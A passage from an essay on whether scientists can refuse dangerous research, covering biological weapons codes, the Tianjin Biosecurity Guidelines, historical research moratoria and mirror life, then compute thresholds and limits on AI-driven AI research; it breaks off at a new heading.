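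### Ways to close the gap

Matthew Meselson wanted biodefence to be as open as other medical research. He told senators in 1989 that, soon after Nixon's decision, the White House had asked nearly 100 people connected with the old weapons programme whether defensive research could be done without secrecy, and most had said yes (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Global Spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, 1990). Okutani later argued in *Structuring Biodefense* that the army's unclassified medical research had improved the country's defences, and that the return to secrecy after 2001 would make the country less safe.

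But openness can also help attackers. In 2002 the US government withdrew old reports from its weapons programme that it had once sold to anyone who asked. Some of them described how to produce dangerous germs. Publishing research also doesn't always reassure other countries. In 2005 the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme, and noted that Chinese military scientists had published studies of airborne germs. Tucker suggested describing defensive programmes in general terms and leaving out technical details. Outsiders would then learn that a laboratory was making resistant anthrax, but they would still have to trust the laboratory's stated reason for making it.

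Yamamoto wanted the army's medical research moved to the NIH, where civilian scientists would judge each project. After 2001 the NIH did receive a large share of the new money, but intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security were also carrying out or planning threat assessments. Reviewers can't judge projects they don't know about, and the White House official responsible for overseeing biological weapons issues had not known about two of the three projects revealed in 2001.

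Foreign inspectors could also look at the work, but the United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001. A State Department official argued the following year that investigators might mistake defensive research for offensive work, according to Government Executive's *Scientist defends federal bioweapons research* (2003). That risk was real, but it also gave other countries a reason to distrust the research.

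A list of risky experiments would give scientists something more definite. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) named seven kinds that experts should review before the work begins, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. The committee didn't think anyone could define legitimate research categorically in advance, so its list identified experiments for review rather than ones scientists should refuse.

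Lists of dangerous germs can also mislead. In 2001 a campaign group called the Sunshine Project accused a German army laboratory of offensive research, partly because its tularaemia bacteria carried a gene for resisting antibiotics. Leitenberg found that the strain had come from Sweden with the resistance genes already in it. The genes were routine laboratory markers, and the drugs concerned weren't the preferred treatments for tularaemia. A list would have covered this harmless strain but not Bacchus, which used only harmless bacteria.

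A pledge could avoid some of these problems by naming acts that scientists can recognise without knowing their government's intentions. Signers could refuse to build devices for spreading germs as weapons. They could also refuse to make a germ more dangerous than any already known, though that would rule out some genuinely defensive vaccine tests. Signers could refuse secret work too, but they might not find out that the work was secret until it was finished. According to the army's 1989 statement, all the programme's work was unclassified, but the army could classify results that revealed a military weakness or an important breakthrough.

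## Do codes of conduct change what scientists do?

A pledge binds only the people who sign it, and most of them already opposed the work. A code of conduct is a written statement of duties that a profession, academy or institution adopts for all its members, so it can also reach scientists who have never thought about weapons. Governments began to promote codes for biologists in 2001, soon after their talks on verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) collapsed.

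### The first codes

In November 2001, a few months after his government rejected the draft verification agreement, President George W. Bush proposed other ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, including a universally recognised code of ethics for bioscientists. The convention's members couldn't agree on anything binding, so they settled for yearly meetings on less divisive subjects. In 2005 they discussed codes of conduct but didn't write one. They concluded that voluntary codes could support the treaty alongside national laws, but that governments were still mainly responsible for carrying it out.

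An international network of science academies, now called the InterAcademy Partnership, published its own principles that year, the *Statement on Biosecurity*. Over 60 national academies endorsed it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023). The academies told scientists to refuse research that has only harmful consequences for humankind and, if they learned of a violation of the BWC, to raise it with the appropriate people or authorities.

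This duty to refuse was narrow, because hardly any research has only harmful consequences. Even Russia's vaccine-resistant anthrax had a possible defensive use. But a microbiologist who turned down a job building germ bombs could at least cite dozens of academies that had told her to do so.

In its 2007 national code, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences went further on reporting. It told scientists to report suspected misuse and institutions to make sure that whistleblowers didn't suffer for it.

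In 2015, the OPCW brought together practitioners from more than 20 countries to write the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. The OPCW meant them as a basis for codes that chemists' own institutions would write, as *The vital importance of a web of prevention* explains. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their work to benefit humanity, protect their materials and equipment from theft and diversion, and report misuse to the relevant authorities. Supervisors should make sure that the people working under them do no harm. The guidelines carry no penalties, but a chemist's report, unlike a biologist's, could in principle lead to an OPCW inspection.

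### From Tianjin to the academies

The best-known guidelines for biologists began as a Chinese proposal. In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a model code, drafted by scholars at Tianjin University, to a BWC review conference, and they followed it with another paper in 2018. That June the university held a workshop with the Chinese foreign ministry and the BWC's support office. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, who had chaired meetings of BWC members, suggested naming the proposal after Tianjin.

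In January 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins centre and the InterAcademy Partnership began turning the model code into general principles. More than 20 scientists from 16 countries discussed drafts at two online workshops that spring (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021, *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists*). The drafters kept in close touch with both the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department (InterAcademy Partnership, *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*). They finished in about six months, which was quick for a joint Chinese and American text when the two governments were on bad terms.

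The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines on 7 July 2021. Its steering committee acted on behalf of more than 140 member academies, so the endorsement doesn't show that scientists in each academy had discussed the guidelines or even heard of them.

### The ten principles

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the full text to the General Assembly in his *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The ten principles are, in brief:

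1. **Ethical standards:** Scientists should respect human life, use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against its misuse.
2. **Laws and norms:** They should know and observe national laws and international agreements, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. **Responsible conduct of research:** They should work with integrity and be aware that others could use biology to develop weapons.
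4. **Respect for research participants:** They should protect the people and animals they study.
5. **Research process management:** They should consider security risks at every stage, and their institutions should set up oversight.
6. **Education and training:** Staff at all levels should learn the relevant laws and norms, and scientists should receive regular training in ethics.
7. **Dissemination of findings:** Scientists and journals should weigh the benefits of publishing against the risk of misuse.
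8. **Public engagement:** Scientists should explain the benefits and risks of biology and argue for its peaceful use.
9. **Role of institutions:** Institutions should make sure that nobody uses their expertise, equipment or buildings for illegal or harmful purposes.
10. **International cooperation:** Scientists should work with colleagues abroad, share good practice and help respond to threats.

Suppose an employer openly offers a microbiologist a job making anthrax weapons. Taking it would violate the second principle, because she would be ignoring the ban. But none of the ten principles explicitly requires her to refuse. They also include no right to report the offer, no protection if she loses her job for objecting, and no penalty for a colleague who accepts.

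A real recruiter would probably tell her that the work was defensive, and the guidelines include no test for whether that is true. The ninth principle makes institutions responsible for preventing misuse of their staff's expertise, which would not have helped Ken Alibek, because his institution was the weapons programme.

The guidelines are therefore weaker on refusing and reporting than the academies' own 2005 statement, although the drafters used that statement and the Hague guidelines as models. One likely reason is that the drafters hoped every BWC member would accept the text, and few governments would happily endorse their own scientists' right to disobey or expose them.

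The drafters meant the guidelines as a source for other codes, not as a finished code. The preamble encourages scientists, institutions and governments to take "elements" from them for their own rules. A university could therefore add a duty to refuse and protection for whistleblowers, but it could also leave out any principle it found inconvenient.

### Endorse, welcome or acknowledge?

China presented the guidelines to a BWC meeting in September 2021, and China and Pakistan hoped everyone would endorse them at the next review conference, the Arms Control Association reported in *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. The American drafters wanted the same. In *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, Cicero, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argued that the principles would help prevent misuse without hindering useful research. The Johns Hopkins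 Center for Health Security told the conference that there were no broadly accepted international principles for biosecurity in research. This somewhat discounted the 2005 statement, but the centre had a point if few people remembered it.

The conference met in Geneva in late 2022. The US government and many others supported endorsing the Tianjin guidelines. But BWC conferences decide by consensus, and by the last day negotiators were cutting whatever might prevent one. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events called the result "consensus by deletion" in *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). He noted in *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) that the deletions included the guidelines, any mention of gender, and a planned database on help for countries attacked with germ weapons.

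The guidelines came up again in the working group that the conference set up. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chairman circulated that October, proposed that members "welcome" the guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". It also encouraged governments to promote voluntary codes and teaching in bioethics.

At the December 2025 session, delegates disagreed even over the word "voluntary". Western European delegates said it was unnecessary, since governments would only be "encouraged" to act, and might weaken the encouragement. Russia wanted a clear line between what was obligatory and what was not. The United States, which had by then changed its position, said it could not agree to a paragraph endorsing only the Tianjin guidelines. Guthrie, in *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), attributed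 the US shift to domestic political change.

China had more success in its own region. At a meeting with members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, participants endorsed the guidelines as "a practical model", according to a summary UNODA (2025) posted in December.

On 17 August 2026 the working group returned to the sentence, which by then said only that members would "acknowledge" the guidelines. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran wanted to "take note" of the guidelines instead. China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge" (CBW Events, *WG9*, 2026). Guthrie's reports on the rest of that week mention no agreement on the sentence. The group's last scheduled session is in December, and any text it adopts will go to the 2027 review conference.

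The guidelines bind nobody, so it's odd that governments have argued so long over a verb. Prestige is probably part of the reason. Tianjin University has described the guidelines as the first international biosecurity initiative named after a Chinese city and featuring "Chinese solutions", which may be part of what American diplomats now dislike about them. Universities and laboratories can adopt the ten principles without waiting for the diplomats to agree.

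### What scientists know about the ban

A code can't influence people who don't know about the problem it addresses. From the mid-2000s Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, two British specialists in biological weapons policy, held dozens of seminars with practicing life scientists, first in British universities and later abroad. They described published experiments that might help someone make a weapon, and asked whether the work should have been done or published. They found little sign that participants knew the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) or had followed the debate about dual use. Few participants thought that life science research added much to the threat of biological weapons.

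According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, studies in Britain, the United States, Australia, Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Uganda and Ukraine also showed that life scientists had little awareness of the treaty or of how others might misuse their work. *Microorganisms*, an article on biosecurity for people who run microbe collections, likewise reports that a decade of surveys found low awareness, which it calls "hardly surprising" because degree courses seldom cover the subject.

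Scientists who work with dangerous germs seem to know more. In Switzerland, researchers who handled harmful agents such as influenza virus told interviewers that they already considered security when designing experiments and often discussed it in the laboratory. Some synthetic biologists, who build or redesign organisms, were also well informed. Participants thought awareness was low elsewhere in biology, even among biosafety officers and managers (*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*). These interviews make the general surveys somewhat less alarming, because a weapons programme needs people who can handle anthrax more than it needs specialists in plant evolution.

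Knowing about the treaty isn't enough, though. Alibek knew about it for almost all of his career in the Soviet programme.

### What they do about it

There is far less evidence about behaviour. In a survey of American life scientists that the National Research Council published in 2009, about 15 per cent of respondents said worries about misuse had already led them to act, for example by dropping a project or turning down a collaboration. Most of the scientists invited didn't reply, and those who worried about misuse were probably more likely to. The result still matters because it concerns decisions scientists made about their own research. But no rule required those decisions, so the survey is better evidence for the influence of individual conscience than for that of codes.

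Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 researchers at a prestigious American university who directly manipulated DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. American and international codes urge these researchers to look for risks in their work and manage them before anything goes wrong. The researchers felt responsible for doing this and were broadly positive about their own efforts, but most fell short of these expectations. The survey covered only one university and relied on self-reports, which if anything should have made the researchers look better. The results suggest that scientists can sincerely accept the values in a code without following it.

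Official reviews of research don't clearly show whether scientists changed their behaviour. Much of the American biodefence research after 2001 was the sort of work that might cause concern. Yet the director of the institute that distributed much of the funding reportedly said that the NIH had never had to conclude afterwards that it had funded or published a study improperly. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* observed in 2014 that people debating the subject had kept returning to the same few experiments since 2003. The small number of cases could mean that scientists were avoiding dangerous projects before anyone had to review them, or that reviewers, who had no agreed way of weighing benefits against harms, rarely recognised such projects.

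A better test would compare laboratories that had adopted a code with similar ones that hadn't, and count how many projects each changed, abandoned or reported. Nobody seems to have done this. It would be hard to do well, because laboratories that choose to adopt a code are probably more careful already. Refusals would be even harder to study, because few biologists are ever offered work they recognise as weapons work.

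### Help for scientists or cover for governments?

Codes may still be useful despite the lack of evidence. Wang and his colleagues argue that biotechnology is spreading too widely for governments to control it through law enforcement alone, so biologists should learn about misuse at university and throughout their careers. A code gives teachers material for those lessons, and it may help most by preventing carelessness, for instance by making a researcher consider the risks before publishing a method.

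A code can also help an employee refuse to work on a project. If a junior scientist tells her manager that a project is wrong, the manager can dismiss this as her personal opinion. But if their institution has adopted a code that forbids the project, she can quote it, and the manager has to explain why it doesn't apply. She doesn't need to be unusually brave or persuasive. This works only if the code is specific enough to quote, which is a good reason to prefer the 2005 wording on refusal to anything in the Tianjin guidelines.

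Codes also work better if somebody can enforce them. South Africa's medical council could bring a case against Wouter Basson because doctors there have to register with it. Most biologists don't need a licence, so no council can bar them from practising. Universities and funding agencies could enforce a code instead by making it a condition of employment or grants, but they would have little power over a secret government laboratory.

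Critics of codes worry that they let governments appear to act while avoiding verification. History gives them some support. Bush proposed a code of ethics months after his government had rejected inspections, and BWC members spent their 2005 meetings discussing scientists' duties instead of negotiating their own. The Soviet scientists behind the largest known violation of the treaty were following state orders, so asking individual biologists to behave better is a strange response.

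But codes didn't cause the failure on inspections. The United States had already rejected the draft agreement when Bush made his proposal, mainly because of concerns about national security and commercial secrets. Governments have also failed to endorse the Tianjin guidelines, which should have been easy if they wanted codes as a convenient substitute for inspections. The working group has also kept codes separate from verification. Its 2025 draft covered codes under science and technology, gave verification its own section, and stated that voluntary openness was no substitute for verification.

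The more serious complaint is about what each section would commit governments to. Members could start work on codes at once. On verification, they had agreed by February 2026 only that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group, and they were still arguing about which parts of the treaty it should discuss, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

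## Have scientists ever stopped a line of research by agreement?

A moratorium is an agreed pause in a line of research. It usually covers a few experiments, often for only some months, so it is easier to see whether scientists have kept to it than to a code of conduct, which covers a whole career. Scientists have tried this kind of restraint with nuclear fission, genetic engineering, bird flu and human embryos. Since December 2024, some have also been trying to prevent the creation of a kind of bacterium that nobody yet knows how to make.

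### Fission papers, 1939–40

Early in 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, it could start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February to suggest that physicists might keep such results to themselves. In March Szilard and Enrico Fermi found that splitting uranium did release extra neutrons, and they held back their papers, although Fermi disliked secrecy.

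Joliot-Curie refused to join them. His team had already published its first evidence of the neutrons. When a colleague of Szilard's cabled on 31 March to ask for a delay, the team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had news of related work. The Americans gave up after a few weeks and published in mid-April. A week later the Paris team published its estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split atom, which was alarming, though too high. Within days two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives.

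Physicists tried again in 1940, after the war had begun. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission, and authors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones. This worked, though the government soon imposed its own secrecy, and the main papers on plutonium stayed out of print until 1946. But the agreement stopped only publication, not research, since most of the physicists wanted their own side to get the bomb before Germany did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had vanished from American journals, inferred that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

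### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. David Baltimore, who had protested against germ weapons in 1969, signed the letter. The pause lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have broken it.

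The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to require stricter containment for riskier experiments. A few experiments remained off limits. The NIH issued rules along these lines in June 1976. Scientists often hold up Asilomar as a model of self-government, but *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos calling it "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the meeting began to settle on guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. The organisers also left germ weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was secretly taking up the same techniques to make them.

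### Bird flu, 2012–13

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin submitted papers describing versions that spread through the air between ferrets. According to the National Academies workshop proceedings *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a US government advisory board first recommended withholding the exact mutations from general readers. It later supported publishing revised papers in full.

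In January 2012, during this dispute, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They included the leaders of both teams, who had already done the disputed experiments. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers ended it in January 2013, saying that governments had had time to review their rules. Those who worked in the United States or with American money still had to wait for new funding conditions. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments of this kind on flu and two other viruses, and it didn't resume until December 2017.

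### Edited embryos, 2015–18

By 2015 a new tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to change genes, including those of human embryos, whose descendants would inherit the changes. That January the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, the legal scholar Alta Charo, Baltimore and others called for a pause. In October UNESCO's bioethics committee said doctors should not make inheritable changes, as UN News (2015) reported. In December the organisers of an international summit advised against using edited embryos to start pregnancies until there was a "societal consensus".

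Nobody defined that consensus. Charo told the National Academies workshop that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled call for prohibition. In 2017 a committee she co-chaired recommended instead that trials be permitted for serious diseases under very strict oversight. Scientists therefore agreed that nobody should do it yet, but they had not agreed on when it would become acceptable.

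In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A few scientists abroad had known. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, had learned of the pregnancy that April and told He that he disapproved, but did not make the pregnancy public. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Charo thought that regulators, academies and professional societies might have stopped He if they had routinely shared concerns with one another.

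After the births, Berg and 17 others called in *Nature* for "a global moratorium on all clinical uses of human germline editing" (quoted in the Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*). Most scientists had already kept to the consensus, and He Jiankui's disgrace probably reinforced it. But commercial interest has grown. By late 2025 the American company Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

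### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things mostly use only one form. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA has right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Its parts would fit together, but they would fit badly with the rest of life. Evolution can't produce a mirror bacterium, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once, so someone would have to build it. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) think that scientists might do this in 10 to 30 years.

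In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that these bacteria might keep multiplying inside the body. Ordinary bacteria often get in through small injuries, and the immune system clears them. But it detects germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and the body struggles to cut mirror proteins into the fragments that help trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria wouldn't necessarily starve either, since *E. coli* and many other bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. They could spread like an invasive species that infects people, animals and crops.

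Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a chemical found only in laboratories. But it might evolve to survive without the chemical, and another laboratory could remove the safeguard fairly easily once the bacterium existed. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

Besides asking for a promise not to build the organism, the warning's signatories wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggested monitoring sales of the materials. They did not want new limits on single mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs, or on most research into building ordinary cells from scratch.

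### How the scientists changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out the danger in 1992, but it seemed remote. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation awarded $4 million for work towards making them, and Chinese and European funders supported related research. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was at the meeting, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended.

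Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was meanwhile studying the risks with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked other experts, who couldn't reassure him. A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove that mirror cells would be catastrophic, but became convinced that they would be.

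Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, gave up the goal of making a mirror cell and became the first author of the warning. Other signatories had also held that goal. Glass had not been building mirror cells himself, but he realised that his 20 years of work on synthetic cells might help someone else do it. These researchers gave up an ambition they had pursued with public money, though they could carry on with most of their other work.

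### Funders and academies

By early 2026 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders had said they would not pay for research aimed at mirror life. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). A February 2025 conference for Asilomar's 50th anniversary produced a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows that it would not pose severe risks. The statement doesn't prove a consensus, because statements needed support from only 10 per cent of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

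UNESCO's bioethics committee, which had opposed inherited gene changes in 2015, recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though Charo noted that it had no means of enforcing one. In February 2026, the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) described severe risks and few foreseeable benefits. A month later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism. In June, Imperiale and Casadevall's *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) applied a framework the two had developed for experiments like those on bird flu, and concluded that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

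The American academies have been more cautious. Participants in their September 2025 workshop reached no consensus, and one thought it was too early even to identify measures for reducing the risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity specialist, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. He considered this a simple request.

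### Did the warning go too far?

The most important critic is Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror versions of biological molecules. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu 2025, *Nature*), he says that a mirror organism is far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research could mean losing medical benefits. The practical dispute is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome would still be a long way from a living cell, and that mirror ribosomes could produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemists can.

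In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, argued against letting research continue until just before the final bad outcome. Stopping earlier seems sensible if the outcome is irreversible, but it means asking people like Zhu to give up something useful and probably harmless in itself.

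Other critics doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on targets of either handedness. Computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* count against his point about antibiotics. His point about immunity is stronger, because the warning depends heavily on immune systems failing, and there is little direct evidence that they would. Researchers could test this further with mirror molecules, without making a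 mirror bacterium, and Fady's organisation is offering grants for this work.

Some critics suspected the signatories' motives. In a comment published by the campaign site GMWatch, the biophysicist Louis Nemzer called the warning "a costless way of appearing tough on biosafety". He thought it let biologists avoid harder arguments about risky virus research. The criticism is unfair to Adamala, but most biologists lose nothing by renouncing an organism they never planned to make.

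Not everyone renounces mirror life research. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on two Japanese symposia, favours an evidence-based framework for its "responsible advancement". The signatories don't believe that anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and they expect few reliable warning signs before somebody succeeds.

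### Comparing the five

| | Size of field | Forbidden act | Commercial and military interest | Funders' support | Could a defector hide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | A few leading teams | Clear: publishing certain results | Both, soon enormous | None in 1939; government backing from 1940 | Not if they published |
| Recombinant DNA | Small, growing fast | Clear: two kinds of experiment | Little commercial yet; secret Soviet military interest | Yes, NIH | Only by not publishing |
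| Bird flu | A few dozen laboratories | Fairly clear | Little | Yes | Only by not publishing |
| Edited embryos | Large, including fertility clinics | Clear, but no agreed end | Commercial | Most public funders; private money available | Yes, until a birth |
| Mirror life | Small | Clear for the organism, disputed for the ribosome | Commercial for molecules; possible military | Several funders | Probably, though materials are unusual |

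The pauses on recombinant DNA and bird flu research held until the scientists themselves ended them. Both fields were small, and their researchers depended on public money and wanted to publish, so anyone who broke the pause would have gained little. The fission agreement failed when it relied on goodwill between rival teams, but worked once journals and a government supported it. He Jiankui raised his own money and kept his work secret until the gene-edited twins were born, so funders and journals had no chance to stop him. He knew his colleagues thought he shouldn't do it, so a clear rule evidently wasn't enough.

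Military interest helped the fission agreement hold because the physicists were keeping secrets from an enemy, but for the same reason the agreement did nothing to stop the bomb.

Five cases can't show which of these features mattered most, especially since several occurred together. The pauses that held were also short and required little sacrifice. These are famous cases, and they would not include a scientist who broke an agreement and was never caught. Restraint on mirror life hasn't really been tested, because nobody can make it yet. None of the five cases involved scientists permanently giving up something that they knew how to do and that a government badly wanted.

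## Can dangerous AI work be defined clearly enough to refuse?

AI researchers would find it harder to name what they refuse to build than the biologists who renounced mirror life, who could name the organism that nobody should build. Dangerous capability work is research that makes AI systems more able to cause large-scale harm or escape human control. That definition describes what the work may lead to, but researchers deciding whether to join a project need to know if the definition covers it.

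To refuse effectively, she needs three things from a definition:

1. She must be able to recognise the forbidden work before she does it.
2. She must be able to separate it from the work she would carry on doing, or refusing will mean leaving the field.
3. She must be able to expect her colleagues to draw the line in the same place. Otherwise another team will take up the project and see nothing wrong with it.

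In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people backed it, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. The call lists dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass manipulation, but leaves governments to decide what to forbid. More specific definitions come from draft treaties, laws and the policies of the companies that train the most capable models.

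### Weapons that choose their own targets

A 2023 US Defense Department directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive regulates such weapons rather than banning them, but a researcher could use its definition to decide what to refuse.

An engineer who writes targeting software for an armed drone will usually know what it is for, but one who improves a camera system's ability to recognise people may not, because the same software can help a rescue drone. Colleagues would also disagree about some weapons. Many people who object to a machine hunting soldiers on its own accept naval guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, though both fit the definition.

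### Training above a compute threshold

Developers train an AI model by running data through it on specialised chips and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They measure the computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For today's language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × pieces of text

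The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Anyone planning the training could have calculated from these two numbers that it would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The most detailed draft treaty would have forbidden that training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes banning any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring inspectors' approval above 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed limiting compute.

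The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks but may carry on training. Anthropic (2026), a leading AI company, proposed the same threshold for American law in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposal would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

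The person who starts a large training run can easily tell whether it crosses a compute threshold, but most researchers never start one. They prepare data, fix software or test ideas on small models, and a threshold doesn't help them decide whether to stop. No particular number of calculations is inherently dangerous, either. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they use compute as a substitute they can measure.

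### AI that does AI research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He describes two extremes, in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At one extreme, companies use AI to write code that filters data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models do this, and that the field needs "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes".

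Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that the company's models would reach if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and training becomes three times as efficient, so progress amounts to a factor of 9. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, or a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

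An earlier version of Anthropic's threshold might have meant doubling researchers' productivity, and even the company's own staff could have misread it. Anthropic corrected the wording in April 2026. Two months earlier, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a previous version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI has a threshold based on a fivefold acceleration lasting several months. A critic argues in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* that about three years' worth of progress could build up before a company crossed it.

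A company can use these thresholds to decide when to strengthen its safeguards, but they are a poor guide for an employee deciding what work to refuse. An engineer who improves an AI coding assistant can't know whether her work will help double the pace of progress, and the company may not find out until the pace has doubled.

Amodei's proposed speed limit is easier to follow. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Häggström (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the company will not apply the new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during that time. Employees can tell when the 14 days are over, but they will have to judge whether a particular project has that aim.

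### Models that help attackers

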